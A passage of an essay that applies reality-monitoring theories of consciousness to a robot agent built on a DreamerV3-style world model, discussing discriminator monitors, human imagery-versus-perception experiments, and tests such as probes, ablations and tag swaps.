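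The model would give the robot a strong gate, since the responsibility signals affect perception, action and learning together, but it is weaker at judging which representations to trust. Because the formula compares modules only with each other, squared errors of 0, 4 and 4 give exactly the same responsibilities as errors of 100, 104 and 104 (about 0.96 for the best module if σ² = 1). Low entropy therefore shows only that one module fits better than the others, and all of them may fit badly. The reward term also mixes usefulness with reality, so an unexpected reward could make a module seem less trustworthy even if it had represented the cup perfectly well. Kawato and Cortese also propose that minimising this entropy helps drive learning. An agent trained that way might become confident without becoming accurate, which is a version of the rewriting that the stop-gradient is meant to prevent.

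### When imagination becomes too good

A discriminator becomes less useful as a source monitor when the world model improves, and a short formula shows why. Suppose that a particular latent state has a probability density of p_obs among observed states and p_img among imagined ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the best possible discriminator outputs

D = p_obs / (p_obs + p_img)

If a state has a density of 0.30 among observed states and 0.10 among states the world model generates, the discriminator outputs 0.75, so the state is probably observed. If the world model improves until both densities are 0.20, the discriminator outputs 0.5 and does no better than chance.

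In Gershman's theory of the brain, a generator produces simulated perceptions and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones, each improving in response to the other. (His printed formula has the generator's density in the numerator, so it gives the probability that a sample is simulated.) He suggests that people experience whatever the discriminator classifies as real. That would explain why people experience the brain's simulations of the edge of the visual field but not its simulations of what lies behind the head, which aren't good enough to pass as real. He calls his discussion of the brain "rampantly speculative" and notes that nobody knows what biological learning rule could carry out the training.

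Adversarial training is a drawback for an engineer because the monitor's outputs train the generator to fool it. One of Butlin and colleagues' proposals uses a version of this setup, in which a second-order network learns to distinguish real pairs of image and percept from synthetic pairs. A threshold on the network's output would then determine the "real" tag. If the generator succeeded, the tag's accuracy would be close to chance.

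Base rates cause trouble well before that point. DreamerV3 produces about fifteen imagined states for every observed one in training. With n imagined states per observed one, the formula becomes

D = p_obs / (p_obs + n · p_img)

For densities of 0.30 and 0.10 and n = 15, this gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 1.50), or about 0.17. The state is still three times as likely under observation as under imagination, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would now classify it as imagined. A monitor that labeled every state as imagined would be correct in 15 cases out of 16.

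That 0.17 is correct for the training data but too low for a working robot. If nine out of ten features in the slots came from the camera while the arm was moving, the same state should score about 0.96. A monitor that kept its training base rate would reject real perceptions, much as Michel's monitor does in blindsight. The engineer can fix this by training on equal numbers of both kinds of feature and then adjusting for the mix the robot will meet. If the densities are equal, no adjustment helps because the output depends only on the base rate.

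### Evidence from outside the state

Once imagined states are statistically indistinguishable from observed ones, a monitor needs information from outside the state to do better than guessing. The current image is the most useful addition. An imagined cup beside the box may look exactly like an observed one, but it conflicts with an image that shows an empty belt. On Michel's account, the brain's monitor lacks such direct access, but the four conditions allow it.

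| Remedy | What it catches | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each feature with the current image | Imagined objects in places that the camera can see | Objects hidden from view, and false images |
| Record when the planner asked for imagined content | The bowl | Content that nobody asked for, such as decoded frames sent to the encoder |
| Move the camera and check how the image changes | A frozen camera | Imagined content that the model updates for the movement |
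| Check with another sense | Anything within reach of the gripper | Everything else |
| Never train the world model to fool the monitor | Any remaining traces of imagination | A world model that becomes accurate by ordinary training |

Keeping the monitor's outputs out of the world model's training is easy, but it only delays the point at which the monitor can no longer distinguish imagined states from observed ones. Dreamer's own loss already pulls the two together, and engineers want it to. Keeping the outputs out could also make the world model's predictions worse than they would otherwise be, since Lamb and colleagues found that training against a discriminator improved their model's predictions.

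Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) discuss the richness of sensory detail as another cue. People who imagine tea-flavoured jelly to decide whether they would like it may leave out the plate. The more vivid their images are, the more likely they are to mistake them for perception. DreamerV3 offers little of this cue, because its dynamics predictor fills in every variable of z_t whether or not it is needed. With slots, the planner could imagine the bowl's size and leave its colour blank, which would save computation and make the bowl easier to recognise as imaginary. The agent could still mistake a real bowl for an imagined one in a dark warehouse, where it can't see colours.

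As in people, no single cue would be enough. The robot's monitor would have to weigh the program's label against the image, the planner's requests and the results of the robot's own movements. For the hidden cup, even all of these together may not clearly show whether its position comes from perception or prediction. In that case, the monitor should report that the position is mostly predicted and estimate its accuracy.

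### What an "imagined" tag would mean

If the monitor correctly tags the bowl as imagined, it is unclear under the theory whether the robot is conscious of it. On the more restrictive reading, a state is conscious only if the monitor tags it as reflecting the world. Gershman takes this view when he links awareness to the decision that a perceptual representation is true. It also fits Michel's explanation of why images that stay fixed on the retina fade. On this reading, the robot would be conscious of the box and, once the cup came out, of the cup, while the bowl would guide its planning unconsciously.

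People are conscious of what they imagine, which is a difficulty for the restrictive reading. Butlin and colleagues sketch a way for a machine to have imagery on this reading. A top-down module drives the perceptual layers to visualise an apple, and if the result is coherent enough, the second-order network tags it as real and the system experiences it. But a "real" tag should also strongly dispose the system to believe that there is an apple, and people who picture one rarely have that disposition. A graded tag would help somewhat, because it would give imagery only a little assertoric force.

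On the more permissive reading, a state becomes conscious when the monitor sends any verdict about it to the belief system, and the verdict determines whether the state seems perceived or imagined. This is the literal reading of Michel's formulation, and it implies that the robot would be conscious of the bowl as something imagined. It accounts well for ordinary imagery but has trouble explaining the fading images. If the monitor classes a fixed image as internal, the person should experience the image as imagined, but the image vanishes instead.

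A defender could reply that the monitor rejects some signals by sending a verdict of "imagined" and others, which it treats as noise, by sending nothing. That would be easy to build, with three outcomes for each feature instead of two. But an engineer could then change whether the robot was conscious of its plans by deciding which rejected features to report, even if the arm moved in exactly the same way. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt the permissive reading or the theory.

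The choice between the readings matters greatly for an agent that imagines as much as Dreamer. On the permissive reading, about 15,000 imagined states in every training step could be conscious if the engineer ran the monitor on training rollouts and sent its outputs to the belief system. If the rollouts stayed outside the monitored slots, none would be. On the restrictive reading, imagined states would be conscious only if the monitor misclassified them.

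### A minimal design and a demanding one

An engineer would have to make much more extensive changes to satisfy a sceptical proponent of the theory than to meet the four conditions on a lenient reading.

| Condition | Minimal design | Demanding design |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared medium | Slots hold seen and predicted features; rollouts stay in separate memory | The planner also imagines in the same slots while the arm is moving |
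| 2. Assessment | The program supplies the source; a small network estimates accuracy | A network infers both from several cues and can overrule the program's label |
| 3. Reference | Each verdict carries a slot, a feature and a time | The same, and the reference follows an object through occlusion |
| 4. Belief and action | Tags weight the input to a planner that reasons about means and ends | Tags weight the input to a reasoner that also uses testimony, can hold a contrary belief and cannot alter the tags |

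Researchers could build the minimal design with current methods, and it would satisfy HOT-2 on a literal reading. Its weakness is that the program still does the source monitoring. It is also close to a Kalman filter with labels attached. The design would qualify under Butlin and colleagues' suggestion about means and ends, but probably not under Michel and Lau's requirement of a general belief system.

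The demanding design answers these objections but creates two problems. Its belief system would most likely be a large model that handles both language and images, and the engineer would have to stop that model from discounting the tags, even though discounting bad evidence is part of what makes such a model useful. The shared slots would also allow the robot to make errors that DreamerV3 cannot make. If the monitor classified the imagined bowl as real, the arm would steer around it, and if the monitor classified the real cup as imagined, the arm would let the cup go by.

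## How to test whether an agent monitors reality

Suppose an engineer builds the cup robot with slots, a monitor and a belief system that follows the monitor's tags, and the robot never swerves around an imagined bowl. That doesn't show that the monitor works, because DreamerV3 never swerves around one either. Psychologists face a similar problem, since people rarely confuse imagination with perception in daily life. They therefore create conditions in which people make mistakes and study what the mistakes depend on.

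### Imagining a pattern that may be there

Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, asked people to imagine a grating, a pattern of tilted stripes, while they watched flickering noise on a screen. On the tenth and last trial, a real grating gradually appeared in the noise without warning, until people could barely detect it. This grating matched the imagined orientation for 146 participants and was perpendicular to it for 126. Participants rated how vivid their imagery had been, from 1 to 5, and then said whether there had been a grating on the screen. Each person took this test only once, because people who know that a real grating may appear start looking for one.

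Dijkstra and Fleming compared three models in which a person judges the grating real if the evidence P exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at 2.5. X is the signal from the screen, V is the signal from imagery, and α scales the screen's contribution. The third column gives P for an invented case with X = 1, V = 2 and α = 1.

| Model | Evidence P | Example | Prediction when the two gratings match |
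|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sources | X | 1 | Matching makes no difference |
| Suppression (the Perky effect) | αX − V | −1 | People judge the grating real less often |
| Mixed sources | αX + V | 3 | People judge it real more often, and more so with vivid imagery |

Participants judged the grating real in 41% of cases when it matched what they were imagining and in 25% when it didn't. When it matched, those who judged it real rated their imagery 3.12 on average, compared with 2.16 for those who thought they had only imagined it. Of the three models, only the mixed one predicts both results.

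Some people might have rated the vividness of the real grating by mistake, so Dijkstra and Fleming showed no grating in a second experiment. Of 339 participants, 40 reported one anyway, and their imagery on that trial was again more vivid (2.80 against 2.29).

One result fits the mixed model less well. In the matching condition, people who missed the real grating had reported more vivid imagery on the earlier trials than people who noticed it (2.48 against 2.11). If everyone used the same threshold, vivid imagers should have noticed it more often. They may use a higher threshold because they are used to vivid images. Dijkstra and Fleming think the threshold varies, and suggest this as one explanation for Perky's opposite finding in 1910. Her participants had little reason to suspect a hidden projector, so they may have attributed even a fairly strong image to their imagination.

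### Brain activity and confidence

Dijkstra, von Rein, Kok and colleagues used a similar task in a brain scanner for *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025). The news site Newsio reports that 26 volunteers took part. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, a grating was present on half the trials, and participants imagined either the same orientation or the other one. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area on the underside of the brain, predicted whether participants would call a grating real, even when they had only imagined it. The researchers think this activity adds up the signals from imagery and perception, and that the anterior insula, which lies beside the frontal lobe, compares the total with a threshold.

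Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, describe the fusiform signals as monitored by higher brain regions, which fits Lau's theory. But the results fit the rival state space account at least as well, because a single dimension of strength alone could produce them. The results also don't show that the fusiform signal causes the judgement. Dijkstra told Scientific American that to show this, researchers would have to stimulate the area and see whether things seemed more or less real, which is technically very difficult.

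One might hope to detect these errors by asking people how confident they are. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, tested this with 102 people and then with another 111. Participants looked for gratings over many trials while imagining the same grating, a perpendicular one or nothing. The analysis separates how well people detect gratings, d′, from how much evidence they require, c:

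d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

H is the proportion of trials with a grating on which a person reports one, F is the same proportion for trials without a grating, and z converts a proportion into units of a standard normal distribution. Imagining the same grating made people report gratings more readily, lowering c from 0.22 to 0.01 in the first experiment and from 0.35 to 0.23 in the second, but it did not make people better at detecting gratings.

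A participant who knew on each trial that imagery was misleading them would need more evidence to report a grating with high confidence than one who didn't know. In the study's simulations, imagery lowers the threshold for reporting a grating from 0.2 to 0. It also lowers the threshold for a confident report from 1.0 to 0.8 in a person with no insight, but leaves it at 1.0 in a person with full insight. The real participants resembled the simulated person with no insight, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out partial insight.

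After the second experiment, participants correctly said that imagining the same grating had made them more likely to report one, with an average answer of 68 on a scale where 50 meant no effect. They seem to have understood their bias in general without correcting for it on individual trials. An agent could likewise base its confidence on the same mistaken evidence as its judgment, so a test of monitoring needs a record of each signal's true source.

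### The same test with an imagined cup

For the robot's version, the belt is either empty or carries a cup in light so poor that the camera can barely detect it. The planner imagines a cup in the same place, in another place, or not at all. The program then mixes the imagined content into the slot that normally holds what the camera sees:

s = (1 − g) s_obs + g s_img

Here s_obs and s_img are the observed and imagined contents of the slot, and g sets how much of the imagined content is mixed in. At g = 0 the slot holds only what the encoder computed, and at g = 1 it holds only the imagined cup. At each value of g, the researcher runs many trials with an empty belt and plots how often the monitor labels a cup as observed.

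(The formula needs slots with continuous values. DreamerV3's categorical samples have nothing between one class and another, so a researcher would have to mix the probabilities before the draw. That would produce a complete cup on some trials instead of a faint one on all of them.)

Suppose the monitor accepts as real 900 of 1,000 dimly lit real cups and 100 of 1,000 weakly imagined ones. Treating the real cups as the signal gives d′ ≈ 2.56 and c = 0. If the imagined cups are stronger and the monitor accepts 300 of 1,000 of them, d′ falls to about 1.81 and c to about −0.38. The monitor is then worse at telling real cups from imagined ones and accepts cups more readily overall.

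A rising curve would resemble the human results, but a monitor could produce it by measuring only signal strength. To test whether the monitor also assesses source, the researcher needs pairs of real and imagined cups that match in strength, position and colour. If the monitor still tells them apart, it must be using something other than strength or content. Ekhlasi and colleagues attempted a similar separation when they looked for a source signal in the brain. They used domain adaptation, a machine-learning technique, to statistically align brain activity from perception with activity from imagination. They then picked out regions where the alignment made the two patterns more alike but did not make it easier to decode which object the person had in mind.

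Cognitive control is another cue worth varying. According to a project description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, the brain may infer reality when sensory signals are strong and cognitive control is low. The robot's researcher could test this cue by having the planner request some imagined cups and inserting others without a request. If the monitor treats a request as evidence that a cup is imagined, it should accept the inserted cups as real more often than the requested ones.

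The test must be hard enough to produce errors, but not so hard that answers are close to chance. When Dijkstra and Fleming first tried a fainter grating, only 12% of people judged it real, and those who did were little better than chance at naming its orientation, so they made it stronger. The robot's researcher would likewise have to adjust the light before the main test.

A researcher can surprise the same robot many times by restoring its saved parameters and memory after each trial, so that it keeps nothing from earlier trials. Dijkstra and Fleming could surprise each person only once, so they needed hundreds of people. However, a thousand trials with one trained robot show only how that robot behaves. To draw conclusions about the design, the researcher has to train several robots of that design from different random starting weights.

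### Withholding the program's label

A monitor that only copied the program's source label would score perfectly on the mixing test at g = 0 and g = 1, so the researcher should repeat the test with the correct label, no label, and a false label.

If performance falls to chance when the label is removed, the monitor was relying on the program's label. A modest fall is compatible with monitoring. A false label is a more revealing test. If an input is labeled "camera" but the cup stays in the same place in the image however the camera moves, a monitor that weighs several cues should sometimes reject the label.

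The faults in the test should differ from those in training. A monitor trained on frozen images and decoded frames may have learned to recognise only those two faults. The researcher could hold back a third fault for the test, such as a camera that sends its images in the wrong order.

### Why decoding the source is not enough

A researcher could also look for information about source inside the agent. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something about the agent's internal states, here whether each was observed or imagined. If a probe classified 95% of DreamerV3's states correctly, that would show that the states contain traces of their source, but not that DreamerV3 monitors them. The probe is a separate classifier that the researcher trained on the correct answers, and DreamerV3's actor might not use the difference at all.

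Dijkstra and Fleming reanalysed brain scans of 35 people who rated how visible some pictures were and how vividly they imagined others. In three areas in or near the frontal lobe, a classifier trained to predict one kind of rating from brain activity predicted the other with 52% to 53% accuracy, against 50% by chance. These areas therefore carry some information about the strength of an experience in a form common to seeing and imagining, but the analysis can't show what the brain does with it.

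One way to get evidence that the monitor uses an internal signal is to check the agent's mistakes. If the monitor relies on the signal, the signal should predict its verdict even when the verdict is wrong, as fusiform activity did in people. The monitor probably doesn't rely on a signal that tracks the true source on every trial but has no relation to the monitor's errors.

The second is to change the signal and see what happens, which is much easier in a program than in a brain. A simple probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a state s and converts it into a probability D that the state was observed:

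ln(D / (1 − D)) = w · s + b

Adding a multiple k of the weights w to the state changes the left side by k‖w‖². To move D from 0.9 to 0.1, the researcher needs a change of about −4.39, so they set k = −4.39 / ‖w‖². The altered state should still decode to a cup in the same place, since otherwise the researcher has changed the scene as well. If the monitor rejects the cup and the belief system stops treating it as present, the agent uses information along the direction of w. Changes of the same size in random directions should have less effect.

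If nothing happens, the agent may not use the information, or it may use it in a form the probe didn't find. A probe can also fail completely on an agent that monitors well, because the agent may identify the source by comparing the state with the current image instead of examining the state alone.

### Removing the monitor

Patients with blindsight keep some visual skill but say they see nothing, which suggests a test of whether the monitor's tags matter. If they do, then after the researcher disables the monitor, the robot's arm should still catch the cup, but its belief system should no longer treat the cup as present. For example, the robot should fail to mention the cup to the technician or include it in a new plan.

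Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, ran an experiment of this kind on small artificial agents in a grid world. Each agent saw one of two cues, obscured by noise, and moved to one of two zones to indicate which it was. It could then bet on its answer, gaining 1 point if it was right and losing 1 if it was wrong, or decline to bet and gain nothing. A component called the self-model received a summary of the agent's internal activity and supplied the information for the bet.

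Phua trained 20 copies of the agent and then replaced the self-model's output with zeros, without retraining. The agents still identified 88.2% of cues, compared with 88.5% before, but their confidence was no longer related to whether they were right. The probability that an agent was more confident on a correct trial than on an incorrect one fell from 0.92 to 0.50, the level expected from guessing. Replacing the self-model's output with noise instead of zeros had the same effect. Phua calls this a synthetic analogue of blindsight.

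Both results follow largely from how Phua connected the parts of each agent. The network that chose actions did not receive the self-model's output, so removing that output could hardly affect the choice. The confidence output received only the self-model's output, so without it the agents gave almost the same confidence, about 0.54, every time. The experiment shows that one can build an agent whose skill and confidence are separate, but an agent with different connections might have lost both or neither.

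Phua's study also concerned the agents' confidence in their answers, not whether they could tell imagined states from observed ones. The agents never imagined anything; they learned by copying a program that had access to the right answers, and Phua trained their confidence directly on whether their own answers were correct. Phua acknowledges that agents trained by reward might behave differently and says that the agents in the study are not conscious.

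Another of Phua's experiments shows why a test needs more than one comparison. Agents with a self-model tolerated more than ten times as much internal noise as similar agents without one, and they remained robust when Phua disabled the self-model and let the action network bypass it. The advantage apparently came from some other difference in design or training rather than from self-monitoring. A researcher who disables the robot's monitor should therefore also train a matching robot that never had one.

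Phua's agents also provide a possible example of information that a probe can find but the agent fails to use. In a version with two shared memory slots instead of four, the agents reported both of two cues correctly in 28.1% of attempts, down from 99.5%. Yet a probe could identify a cue from their internal activity almost perfectly. The comparison is imperfect because the probe had to identify only one cue and the agents had to report two.

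Setting every tag to zero in the cup robot would give a misleadingly clear result. The gate multiplies attention by the tag, so a zero always blocks all perceptual content. It is more informative to change the tags in several ways and see whether beliefs change accordingly.

| Change to the tags | Prediction if beliefs follow the tags |
|---|---|
| Set all of them to 0 | The robot believes in neither the seen cup nor the imagined bowl |
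| Set all of them to 1 | It believes in both |
| Shuffle them among the features | It makes both kinds of mistake |
| Swap those of the cup and the bowl | It believes in the bowl and not the cup |

The gate guarantees that the attention weights change, but not that the beliefs do. Later layers could learn to amplify weak inputs, or the belief system could infer from the arm's movements that there is a cup. The swap is the strongest of the four tests because its predicted result is a specific false belief, whereas a loss of beliefs could also come from general damage to the robot.

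A closer imitation of blindsight would leave the monitor connected but make its expectations out of date, as in Michel's explanation. The researcher could halve all activity in the slots, including the noise, and give the actor time to adapt. The monitor should then reject cups that the arm still catches. Correcting only the monitor's expectations should restore the beliefs. Unlike cutting a connection, this would test the proposed mechanism.

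### Clues that give the source away

In many agents, something other than the state reveals whether the agent is imagining. A monitor or probe could learn to use that clue and pass every test above without assessing perceptual content.

| Clue | How it gives the source away | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Step number | Thinker receives a number that identifies imaginary steps | Remove it, or give observed and imagined states the same numbers |
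| Noise level | Dreamer 4 receives the noise level of each frame, which may differ between recorded and generated frames | Use the same level for both |
| Actions | Rollouts use the current actor's actions, while recordings contain older ones | Use the same actions for both |
| Content | Bowls appear only in the planner's scenarios | Show the camera real bowls too |
| Frequency | The monitor has seen fifteen imagined states for every observed one | Use equal numbers |
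| Traces of mixing | A mixture may look like neither perception nor imagination | Mix two observed states as a comparison |

The last control matters most for the curve of false "observed" verdicts. If the monitor also rejects a mixture of two observed cups, it may be detecting damaged states instead of imagined ones.

A robot at work has a record of when its planner requested a bowl. If the controls remove every clue of this kind, a monitor that would work well in practice may fail the test. It is better to run the test with and without each clue, which shows how much the monitor depends on it.

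### Results for and against monitoring

No single test covers all the conditions. The table gives results that would count for and against monitoring, assuming the controls are in place.

| Test | Counts for monitoring | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Equally strong real and imagined cups, no label | The monitor separates them better than chance | It accepts both equally often |
| False label | Strong evidence in the state can overrule it | The verdict always matches the label |
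| A new fault in the camera | The monitor rejects the affected features | It accepts everything from the encoder |
| Tags swapped between cup and bowl | Beliefs about each object change to match | Beliefs stay the same |
| Technician says that the camera is stuck | The belief system accepts this but still has to override the cup's tag | The tag stops having any effect |

DreamerV3 would do badly on all of these, because it has no verdicts to score and no tags to change.

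The results are harder to interpret when the world model is so good that real and imagined cups produce identical states. The researcher could repeat the test on versions of the world model saved earlier in training, when its imagined cups were less accurate. The monitor is assessing the evidence it has if it can tell real cups from imagined ones in the early versions and gradually loses that ability as the world model improves, but not if it accepts even the crude early cups as real.

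A monitor that assesses both source and reliability should judge that the agent's representation of a cup seen through a dirty lens probably has an external source but is probably inaccurate. For a hidden cup on a steady belt, it should judge that the representation is probably accurate but probably doesn't have an external source. If the monitor's two outputs always rise and fall together, it has only one measure, which would be evidence for the rival account's kind of monitor instead of Lau's.
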